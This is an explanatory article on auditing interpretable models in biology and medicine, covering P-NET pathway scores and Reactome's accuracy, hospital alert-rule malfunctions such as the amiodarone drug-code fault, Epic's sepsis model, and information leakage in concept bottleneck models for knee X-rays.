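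Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers, using 4,729 tumour samples in total. Before correction, the correlation between the importance scores for any two cancers was between 0.55 and 0.83. This is suspiciously high, since a gene such as AR should matter much more in prostate cancer than in colorectal cancer. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. Much of the similarity therefore came from something that was present even with random labels. However, the drop doesn't prove that the corrected scores are right, because subtracting one noisy set of scores from another also lowers correlations, and nobody knows how similar the true rankings should be.

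P-NET's pathway scores were consistent between runs even when the labels were random. This casts doubt on Glettig and colleagues' more favourable interpretation. They found that the scores were more consistent than those of a randomly wired network, and took this as a sign that the links represent relevant biology. The consistency could instead come from the hubs in Reactome, which a randomly wired network lacks.

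Glettig and colleagues also trained P-NET to predict whether cancer cells have a mutation in TP53. TP53 is known to act in several of the highest-scoring pathways, which is encouraging. But the top three in the layer with the narrowest pathways included "Trafficking of AMPA receptors", a process best known from nerve cells.

The hubs may also reflect what scientists choose to study. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of models built on drug and disease databases, warns that well-studied subjects have more entries than their biological importance justifies. A model trained on such a database can learn this pattern, and an accurate explanation of the model will repeat it. No method of scoring nodes that uses the database alone can separate biological importance from scientific attention, so the database needs to be tested against experiments.

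### How accurate Reactome is

Biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience compile Reactome, and outside specialists review their entries. According to *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026*, the September 2025 version covers 11,630 gene products and 16,002 reactions, with 41,373 literature references. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so Reactome still lacks many of them.

Wright, Orlic-Milacic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the predictive accuracy of curated biological pathways in a public knowledgebase*, tested whether Reactome can predict the results of experiments. They converted the diagrams of ten cancer-related pathways from a 2018 version of Reactome into networks of arrows, each marked as activating or inhibiting. Then they predicted how making a gene at the start of a pathway more or less active would affect a product at the end.

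The model predicts a gene's effect on a product by following the arrows between them and counting the inhibiting ones. If gene A inhibits protein B, and B inhibits product C, then more A means less B and therefore more C. If the number of inhibiting arrows is odd, more of the gene means less of the product. If there is no route from the gene to the product, or if two routes have opposite effects, the model predicts no change.

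This produced 4,968 predictions, and a literature search found published experiments for 847 of them. Reactome's curators got 670 of the 847 right. Their average accuracy across the ten pathways was 81 percent, compared with 75 percent for an algorithm that used the same diagrams and 33 percent for random guessing. The curators' accuracy ranged from 56 percent, for a pathway that prepares cells to copy their DNA, to 100 percent for the RAF/MAP kinase cascade, which relays growth signals. Accuracy did not depend on the size of the pathway, but it was lower for pathways with a larger share of steps that switch genes on or off.

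| Curators' prediction | Experiments agreed | Experiments disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The product changes | 619 | 66 |
| No change | 51 | 111 |

The curators were right 90 percent of the time when they predicted a change, but only 31 percent of the time when they predicted no change. For 95 of the 111 effects they missed, Reactome had no route between the gene and the product. Of all 177 errors, 160 came from missing information, 7 from incorrect entries and 10 from the curators' own reasoning. The links in Reactome are therefore mostly reliable, but a missing link is weak evidence that two things are unconnected.

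Publication bias probably exaggerates this contrast, because researchers are more likely to publish an effect than the lack of one. "No change" made up 46 percent of all predictions but only 19 percent of those with published experiments.

The overall accuracy of 81 percent is probably too high. For 298 of the 847 cases, the evidence included a paper that Reactome already cited, so the test partly checked the database against its own sources. The curators were right in 95 percent of those cases, which means they were right in about 70 percent of the other 549.

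Wright and colleagues tested chains of cause and effect inside pathways, but P-NET uses only the lists of which genes belong to which pathway and which pathways belong to broader ones. The 81 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many of P-NET's links are correct. If Reactome records an activating step as inhibiting, P-NET is unaffected, because training determines whether each weight is positive or negative. A missing route between two members of a pathway doesn't affect P-NET either, since both genes still feed into that pathway's node.

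P-NET does worse when Reactome leaves a gene out of a pathway altogether. Wright and colleagues' test couldn't detect this because they chose their starting genes from each pathway's existing members. They describe one likely cause of these omissions, the arbitrary boundaries between pathways. Reactome often spreads one biological process over several diagrams, so a gene may act on a process whose main pathway doesn't list it.

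P-NET has nodes for 9,229 genes, but its mutation data cover 14,378, so more than 5,000 genes with data can't affect any prediction. Either Reactome's coverage or some other filter excluded them.

### How much curation changes a database

Many biological databases are less carefully made than Reactome. Software assigns each protein a function, usually based on its resemblance to a protein that someone has studied, and curators later correct some of the entries. In *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026) measured how much those corrections change. BioCyc is a collection of databases, each covering the genes and pathways of one organism, in most cases a microbe. They compared ten bacterial databases before and after curation.

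Curators renamed about a quarter of the proteins. Some of the new names differed only in style, but the team estimates that the described function changed for an average of 13 percent of each genome's proteins. One "laminin-binding surface protein", for example, became a zinc-binding lipoprotein. The share of proteins with a changed description of function ranged from 5 to 23 percent, and one of the lowest figures came from a genome that another laboratory had already curated.

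The effects on pathways were larger. Curators changed the reactions assigned to 46 percent of enzymes and added or removed an average of 90 pathways per genome, compared with about 205 at the start. For *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*, a bacterium used in food production, they deleted 74 of 206 pathways and added 69. A neural network wired from the uncurated version would have had nodes for the 74 deleted pathways and none for the 69 added ones.

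These figures are counts of changes, and Caspi and colleagues don't claim to have measured the gain in accuracy. The percentages also don't apply to Reactome, where people write the entries from the start. They are a warning for anyone hoping to build a similar model of a less-studied organism, because curating one bacterial genome takes one person two weeks to three months.

Older estimates of the error rate are even higher, but they describe databases from long ago. *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (Jones, Brown and Baumann, 2007) put it at 28 to 30 percent for curated entries in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. The estimate was 49 percent for entries that curators had based on similarity to another protein, and 13 to 18 percent for the rest. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*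 (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) says that the extent of error in current databases is still poorly understood. It describes a mistake about one set of enzymes that began in the 1990s and persisted for more than 20 years because databases copy entries from each other.

Reactome publishes a new version every three months, but a trained P-NET keeps the links it started with. The database also lags behind new research. *Application of Large Language Models for Annotating Genes into Reactome Pathways* describes a system in which a language model suggests genes to add to existing pathways and finds papers that might support each suggestion. The system could fill many of the gaps that caused errors in the test by Wright and colleagues, but it could also add plausible mistakes if curators approve suggestions too readily.

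### Whether training removes false links

In principle, training can correct a false link but not a missing one. *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training corrects false links in practice, using LEMBAS, a neural network that simulates how signals travel inside a cell. Each weight in LEMBAS represents a documented interaction between two molecules, so it resembles Fortelny and Bock's network more than P-NET.

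The team added 100 random false links to each network, trained it, and compared the weights of the false links with those of the real ones. They used three datasets. Two recorded how macrophages, a type of immune cell, respond to various substances, and the third was synthetic, so the team knew the correct weights. They trained 50 networks on each dataset at each of three strengths of L2 regularisation, 450 in all.

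L2 regularisation is a soft constraint that penalises the square of every weight. Suppose a link's best weight is a, and moving the weight to some other value w increases the error by h(w − a)². The number h measures how much the predictions depend on the link. With a penalty of λw², training settles on

w = a × h / (h + λ)

If λ is 0.1, a link with h = 1 keeps 91 percent of its best weight, while a link with h = 0.01 keeps 9 percent. Predictions usually depend little on a false link, so its weight should shrink much more than a useful link's.

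Nordenstorm and colleagues measured the shrinkage with a ratio they call the relative residual area. It is, in effect, the average size of the false links' weights divided by that of the real links' weights. A ratio of 0 means that training has eliminated the false links, and a ratio of 1 means that their weights are, on average, as large as those of the real links.

The ratio was below 1 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and regularisation strength. It was lowest for the synthetic data, and stronger regularisation generally reduced it. The two combinations where it was not below 1 both used the larger macrophage dataset, at low and medium strength. Medium strength also gave the most accurate predictions on that dataset, so a developer who tuned the network for accuracy alone would have chosen a setting that failed to suppress the false links.

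The ratio is an average, so some false links may keep large weights even when it is low. The team looked for a cutoff below which all weights could safely be deleted, but found none that worked across the datasets. Regularisation also shrinks the weights of real links, and the ratio won't show this if the weights of real and false links shrink together. On the synthetic data, networks with lower ratios tended to have more accurate weights, but the correlation was modest (−0.38).

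Random links are also easier to remove than many real mistakes would be. A false entry often has a plausible basis, such as a similarity between two proteins or an interaction that occurs only in another type of cell. The wrongly linked molecule may then correlate with the right one, which makes training more likely to keep the link.

The experiment can't show how well a network performs when links are missing, because LEMBAS resets every undocumented connection to zero after each training step. Fortelny and Bock provide limited evidence on this, from a small simulated network rather than real data. They shuffled some of its links, which removed true links as well as adding false ones, and could still tell strongly predictive nodes from weak ones. In the Reactome test, missing information caused far more errors than incorrect entries did, so training can correct only the less common problem.

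Nordenstorm and colleagues suggest including uncertain links and letting training remove the wrong ones. This makes sense when there is plenty of data. But each added link weakens the guarantee the wiring provides, and P-NET's training data may be too small to show which of many uncertain links are wrong.

### What an auditor should ask for

Before relying on the explanations of a model like P-NET, an auditor should ask its developers for several tests.

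- The developers should retrain the model with many seeds and report how much each score varies. Cost is no excuse in P-NET's case, because Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained all their copies on a business laptop.
- Each importance score should appear next to the scores from shuffled labels and from equally informative inputs. An auditor should treat a node that scores high in all three as unproven rather than unimportant.
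- The model should be able to find a signal that someone has planted. In Miller and colleagues' test with an artificial signal in one gene, P-NET ranked that gene first whenever its predictions were clearly better than chance. When they were close to chance, the ranking meant nothing.
- The developers should change the value of a supposedly important node and check that the prediction changes as expected. The controls used by Esser-Skala and Fortelny change the training data, so they don't test this directly.
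- No information about the test patients should leak into training. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* shows how much this can matter. After the researchers fixed leaks and errors in matching data to genes, an almost entirely different set of genes looked important. Removing two of the genes they had originally highlighted even improved the model's accuracy.
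- The documentation should name the version of the database and list the genes that have no node. The developers should also retrain the model on a newer version and report which explanations change.
- To test the effect of errors in the database, the developers should add false links and, separately, delete well-established ones. Deleting links matters more for a source like Reactome, whose main weakness is missing information.
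- For decisions about individual patients, the developers should compare the model with one of a different design. The *Reusability report* (2023) on P-NET found that a given design tends to misclassify the same patients however often it is retrained, while other designs misclassify different ones. Retraining P-NET with new seeds would therefore not reveal which patients it consistently gets wrong.

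## A hospital alert that stopped when a drug code changed

P-NET combines links from a database with weights from training, so it can be hard to tell which of them caused an error. A written rule is simpler because it involves no training. Large hospitals run hundreds or thousands of such rules in their electronic record systems. When a patient's record meets a rule's conditions, an alert appears on the doctor's screen, for example to suggest a test. Anyone who can read the rule can predict what it should do with a given record.

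Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule about amiodarone, a drug that steadies the heartbeat. Amiodarone often makes the thyroid gland underactive and sometimes makes it overactive, so the hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* (2026) followed 1,306 patients for 18 months after they started long-term treatment, and 17.3 percent had no thyroid test in that time. About a quarter of those who were tested developed a thyroid disorder.

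### The line that broke

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe how the rule failed. (This is not the Wright who tested Reactome.) In plain words, with the drug's internal code filled in, the rule was:

1. The patient's medication list contains drug code 40 (amiodarone).
2. The patient has been taking the drug for at least a year.
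3. The record shows no TSH test in the past year.
4. If all three conditions hold, suggest a TSH test.

In November 2009, the record system's code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Line 1 failed for everyone who started the drug after the change. Patients who were already taking it kept code 40 in their records, so the alert still worked for them. Here is what the rule would have done in 2012 for two imaginary patients who had never had a TSH test.

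| | Started amiodarone in 2008 | Started amiodarone in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug code in the record | 40 | 7099 |
| Line 1: code is 40 | True | False |
| Line 2: at least a year on the drug | True | True |
| Line 3: no recent TSH test | True | True |
| Result | Alert appears | No alert |

Because the alert requires a year of treatment, the change had no visible effect until late 2010. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as some patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it under the new one.

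In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the record system for a comparison of several vendors' products and happened to choose this alert as an example. It did not appear for several test patients who had taken amiodarone for more than a year without a TSH test. Staff traced the problem to the drug code and corrected the rule the next day.

Wright and colleagues estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a trend to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for quieter weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 alerts during the fault, but only 23,519 appeared, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29 percent. Fewer than 9,774 patients were affected, because the same patient can trigger the alert many times, and some doctors probably ordered the test without a reminder.

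The rule was guaranteed to work only while 40 was the code for amiodarone. Reading the rule would not have exposed the fault, because every line still described what the hospital wanted; an auditor would have had to compare it with the current drug dictionary. Tracing alerts back to their cause wouldn't have helped either, because the fault was that alerts were missing.

### Three more faults at the same hospital

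The team then graphed the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. An alert for lead tests in two-year-olds stood out because it had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and on smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident, and left their values blank. The software treated blank conditions as false, so the alert stopped appearing.

In this case, reading the rule would have been enough to spot the error, since a rule for two-year-olds shouldn't check smoking status. Finding out what had happened was harder. The log that staff kept by hand showed no change to the rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes. Someone had eventually removed the two conditions, again without recording the change.

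The other two faults produced too many alerts, and users reported them quickly. In one, after a software upgrade that included a minor clean-up of the code, the system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. The other affected an alert that suggests drugs such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who aren't already taking one. After a server restart, a separate service that classifies drugs stopped placing any drug in this group, so the alert also appeared for patients already on aspirin.

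| Alert | What changed | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | Drug code | 9,774 missing | November 2009 to February 2013 |
| Lead test | Two blank conditions | 176,708 missing | 850 days |
| All alerts | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days |
| Aspirin and similar drugs | Drug classification service | 69,592 extra | 19 days |

### How common such faults are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who are responsible for their hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced an alert malfunction, and 19 had at least one a year. Eighteen had seen faults caused by software upgrades, and 18 had seen faults caused by changes to codes or data fields. Users had reported faults to 24 of the officers, while only nine had found any through routine testing. None was totally confident that their hospital would catch every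 fault before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, and people who had experienced faults may have been more likely to reply, so the survey can't reliably show how common malfunctions are across hospitals.

Two years later, Wright, Ai and colleagues classified 68 faults from 14 health care organisations across the United States (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*).

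| Cause | Faults |
|---|---|
| Sound design, but an error in building the rule | 14 |
| Error in the design itself | 11 |
| New code or term, rule not updated | 10 |
| Defect in the record software | 10 |
| Error in moving rules between computer systems | 7 |
| Change in the values or units of the data | 6 |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 |
| Other | 6 |

Someone reading the rules carefully might catch the 25 faults in design or construction, but would probably miss most of the others, which came from the surrounding software and data. Just over half of the 68 alerts had never worked correctly.

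Alerts that appeared when they shouldn't outnumbered missing alerts by 33 to 18. But users reported more than half of the faults, and they are much more likely to notice an unwanted alert than a missing one, so missing alerts are probably undercounted. At one hospital, an outside service's advice on imaging orders stopped reaching the record system for four days. Alerts fell from over 1,000 a day to zero. Nobody complained, but automated monitoring caught the problem.

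Hospitals can avoid some coding faults by having a rule refer to a drug's ingredient, so that it covers new products automatically. However, the rule can then cover products it shouldn't. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital alert for smokers who weren't taking any drug to help them quit. The hospital's list of such drugs included every product containing varenicline. When US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes in 2021, it was automatically included. The alert then stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray and took nothing to help them quit. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

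The most systematic search was at an Oregon hospital using record software from Epic, a large commercial supplier. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of counts for 226 alerts and found 21 suspicious patterns. Eight had innocent explanations and four were faults, none of which users or staff had noticed. For example, a reminder to give flu vaccines before discharge was missing for two winters because the employee who normally switched it on was on leave. The other nine remained unexplained. Editing a rule overwrote the old version, so it was hard to reconstruct what had happened years earlier.

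### A learned alert for sepsis

Epic also supplies an alert that uses a trained model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a risk. This is one of the simplest kinds of learned model, but the formula was proprietary. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the alert.

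In 2021, Wong and colleagues found that the model had an AUC of only 0.63. At the threshold they tested, it caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and a later test by Kamran and colleagues. When that test counted only predictions made before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The first version's AUC varied widely between hospitals, from 0.47 to 0.83 according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

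One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's output partly reflected the doctor's judgement. Anyone who saw the list of inputs could have suspected this, but showing how much it mattered required a test on patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

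It still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. The results also leave out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

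Mass General Brigham, the health system that now includes Brigham and Women's, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. For more than five months in 2024, the model scored patients, but doctors did not see the scores. Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 visits. The AUC was no lower for predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. At a threshold that caught 82 percent of cases, about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis, and the typical warning came 3.4 hours ahead.

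### Noticing, diagnosing and repairing a failure

Whether staff notice a failure depends largely on whether the system sends unwanted alerts or misses needed ones. Unwanted alerts from either a rule or a trained model annoy people, who then complain. Missing alerts are easier to detect with a rule than with a trained model, provided someone checks, because the rule specifies who should get one. A few test patients were enough to expose the amiodarone fault.

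Even a good model will miss some cases of sepsis, so no single patient can show that the sepsis model is performing badly. To judge its performance, evaluators need thousands of patients and an agreed definition of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, 1.2, 2.0 or 2.9 percent of visits counted as sepsis, depending on which of three standard definitions Dutta and colleagues used.

Rules are also easier to diagnose, as long as the hospital keeps a record of changes. The amiodarone fault was in one number in one line. But diagnosing the lead-test fault required backup tapes, and the nine unexplained patterns in Oregon show that a readable rule can still behave in ways its owners can't explain. For the first sepsis model, Wong and colleagues can only suggest possible contributors to its poor performance, including the use of antibiotics as an input.

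The clearest advantage of rules is that they are easier to repair. Staff fixed the amiodarone rule in a day, whereas fixing the sepsis model took a new design, and Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 visits before the silent test. But repairing a rule can have side effects. In one case from the taxonomy of 68 faults, someone corrected a list of heart disease codes for one rule and broke another rule that used the same list.

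The fault that stopped the amiodarone alert can also affect a trained model. Staff at Mass General Brigham had to match the sepsis model's inputs to entries in their own records. If a laboratory later changed the code for a test, the model might treat the result as missing and calculate a score without it. The scores would then become slightly less accurate, which would be harder to notice than an alert that disappears.

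### Readable is not the same as monitored

The hospital's staff could have read the amiodarone and lead-test rules at any time during the years those rules were failing. People can audit a rule they can read, but someone still has to check what it does in use.

One way to detect a broken alert is to track how often it appears. Kassakian and colleagues tried control charts, which flag a count that strays far from its historical average or stays on one side of it for a long time. The charts detected 18 of 19 patterns that an expert had found suspicious by eye, but they also flagged 44 alerts that the expert considered normal. About a third of the alerts had no stable history to compare against. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes a comparison in which six other methods all found the known faults in four decision support systems, but this doesn't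 show how many unknown faults they would miss.

Another approach is to look at which alerts staff dismiss. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) did this for about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all dismissals. One of them warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions, and staff began dismissing it much more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it.

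Interviews suggested other causes. The clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who considered infection surveillance outside their job. The team recommended showing it only to infection control staff. The hospital's practice had changed while the alert's rule and codes stayed the same. However, this kind of screening relies on staff dismissing alerts, so it can't find an alert that has stopped appearing.

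Test patients are better suited to catching silent failures, because the tester knows in advance which alerts should appear. Wright and colleagues recommend testing existing rules in the live system after any related change or major software upgrade. The test records need to be new. A test patient created in 2008 would have kept code 40, so the amiodarone alert would have passed every check while failing for patients who had just started the drug.

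## An X-ray model that must reason through named findings

A hospital rule is readable because its conditions are entries in a record, such as a drug or a missing test. An X-ray is hundreds of thousands of pixel values, with no such entries. A concept bottleneck model creates such entries by first scoring the image for findings that doctors already use.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built an X-ray model for osteoarthritis of the knee. Radiologists grade this disease from findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. The model scores ten such findings and uses those scores to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3.

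### Two stages and three ways to train them

The model computes

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the image and g is the first stage, an image network that outputs the ten scores. The second stage, f, is a much smaller network that turns the scores into the predicted grade, ŷ. Designers fix the list of findings and the rule that nothing else reaches f. This guarantees that two X-rays with identical scores get the same grade, however different the images are. The names also have more behind them than those of P-NET's pathway nodes, because training pushes each score towards a radiologist's label.

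Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages.

- In independent training, g learns to predict the findings from images, and f separately learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' findings.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predicted scores, including their mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the findings. If λ is zero, the findings don't matter and the model is an ordinary network.

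They used 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients. They also built a model that identifies 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no features, such as whether the wing is red. Many later studies use the same bird photographs.

| Training | Error in knee grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no named findings | 0.441 | 17.5% |

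The knee error is a root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. Going through named findings did not increase the error on knees, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points.

The bottleneck models coped better when the backgrounds of the bird photographs changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one type of background for training and a different type for testing. The ordinary network's error rate in identifying species was 63 percent, compared with 48 to 50 percent for the bottleneck models. Several species share each feature, so the feature appears against several backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to rely on any one of them.

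They also tried to recover the knee findings from the ordinary network after training. The average error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. If designers know which findings matter, training a model to predict them works better than looking for them afterwards.

### Correcting a finding

A clinician who disagrees with one of the scores can replace it, and the second stage then recalculates the grade. This is called an intervention. Suppose the second stage is linear and uses three findings, with made-up weights:

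grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.3 × bone spurs + 0.2 × hardened bone

The model scores the narrowing as 2, but the clinician looks at the X-ray and judges it to be 1.

| | Narrowing | Bone spurs | Hardened bone | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.95 |
| After the correction | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.35 |

The grade falls by 0.6 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 0.6, and anyone who knows the weights could have predicted this. But the formula doesn't explain why the first stage, which is still an opaque image network, scored the narrowing as 2.

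In the knee experiment, correcting two findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made the corrections, not clinicians. It replaced the model's scores with labels from the dataset, starting with the findings that had helped most on a separate set of patients. Real clinicians would make some mistakes.

How much corrections helped depended on the model's design. A linear second stage, like the one in the example, benefited less than a small neural network did, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Independent training gave the best results once all ten findings were correct, since its second stage had learned from true findings. When they trained a joint model with λ at only 0.01, its scores no longer quite measured the findings they were named after, and corrections made its grades slightly worse.

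### How scores carry more than their names

A score leaks when it carries information about the answer beyond the finding it is named for. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, tested for leakage on the same knee data by shrinking the bottleneck to a single finding. They trained a joint model for each of the ten findings and compared it with a model given the radiologists' value for that finding.

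Predicting the grade from the true value of a single finding gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Predicting it from a joint model's score for a single finding gave errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten findings. Each of these scores must therefore contain much more than the finding it is named after. Scores from independently trained models did about as well as the true values, so they showed no such sign of leakage.

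Leakage is possible because the scores are soft, meaning they can take any value in a range. Koh and colleagues left rare findings such as cysts out of their list. Suppose two knees have grade 1 bone spurs, but only one has a cyst. A joint model could score the spurs as 1.1 in the knee with the cyst and 0.9 in the other. Both scores look right to a clinician, but the second stage can learn to treat them differently. Joint training rewards this because it makes the final grade more accurate and barely increases the error in the findings.

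Scores can leak information even if the first stage is trained without the final answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using a dataset with no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The true answers are always "no", so the second stage should have done no better than chance, yet it was right 69 percent of the time. The scores reflect how closely each digit resembles a 4 or a 5, which gives the second stage information about which digit it is.

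Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. When exactly one of those two is positive, the answer depends on the third number, so a model using only the true values of the two concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained model reached 0.999 by encoding information about the third number in the two concept scores.

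Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe how this could harm a patient. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score then unknowingly changes the model's information about spread too.

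### Detecting leakage

High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage, as the example of the two knees shows. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage by training two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concept labels and the other from the model's concept scores. If the classifier trained on the scores is more accurate, the scores are leaking.

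*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a stricter test, which retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still does better than chance must be getting its information some other way. The study also found strong leakage in LF-CBM, a model whose second stage gets information about the answer from continuous concept scores.

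Other researchers calculate a leakage score, such as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. A low score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, but ECBM scored near zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. An auditor therefore also needs to change the concepts and check that the answer changes.

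### What the repairs cost

The strictest way to prevent leakage is to train the stages independently and round every score to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues consider such a model free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about an image.

Independent training alone raised error only slightly in Koh and colleagues' experiments, from 0.418 to 0.435 on knees and from 20 to 24 percent of birds misidentified. The loss of accuracy is much larger when the list has large gaps. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) used only 22 bird features. An independently trained model identified 47.6 percent of birds correctly, while a model with 500 unnamed numbers in addition to the 22 features reached 73.3 percent.

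Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. The leaky model needs an extra loss term that penalises wrong answers when the true values of all the named features are inserted during training. With this term, the model responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for a species matched the independent model's, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained with different random seeds.

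This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named features sensibly, but it doesn't show that those features explain its answers. The leaky model must have been right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the independent one was wrong, probably because of the 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a sealed model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either. But only a sealed model guarantees that nothing outside the list affects the answer.

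A leaky model can also perform worse when a user corrects only some of its named features. The unnamed numbers stay the same when a named one changes, so the second stage may receive a combination that did not appear in training. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird features and corrected the features in 512 random orders. Even with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, 91.2 percent of the orders at some point raised the model's average loss above its level with no corrections.

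Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss, which reduced the figure to 51.4 percent and left accuracy at about 78 percent. The increases were small even before the penalty was added, but they are averages over many photographs and could hide larger harm in individual cases. A clinician usually has time to correct only a few findings, so partial correction is normal.

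### When the labels are wrong

The knee model learns what a bone spur is from radiologists' labels, which have gaps. Two radiologists graded each knee, but only one assessed most of the findings. In patients who never reached a certain grade in either knee, nobody assessed any finding except narrowing. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in recording the missing findings as absent, so a small spur in a nearly healthy patient is labeled as no spur. This also makes the labels match the grade more closely than real spurs do, which may have exaggerated the benefit of corrections.

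In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wrong labels by flipping a random share of them in the bird data.

| Labels flipped | Features predicted correctly | Species identified correctly | Species correct after fixing every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

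Each bird has 112 features, so a small fall in the accuracy of the features causes a large fall in the accuracy of the answer. In a typical photograph, about four features are wrong at 96.5 percent accuracy and about nine at 91.6 percent. The last column shows that with 20 percent of labels flipped, most of the damage is in the first stage, and a user could still repair it by correcting the features by hand. With 40 percent flipped, the second stage has also learned the wrong connections, and correcting every feature no longer restores the accuracy.

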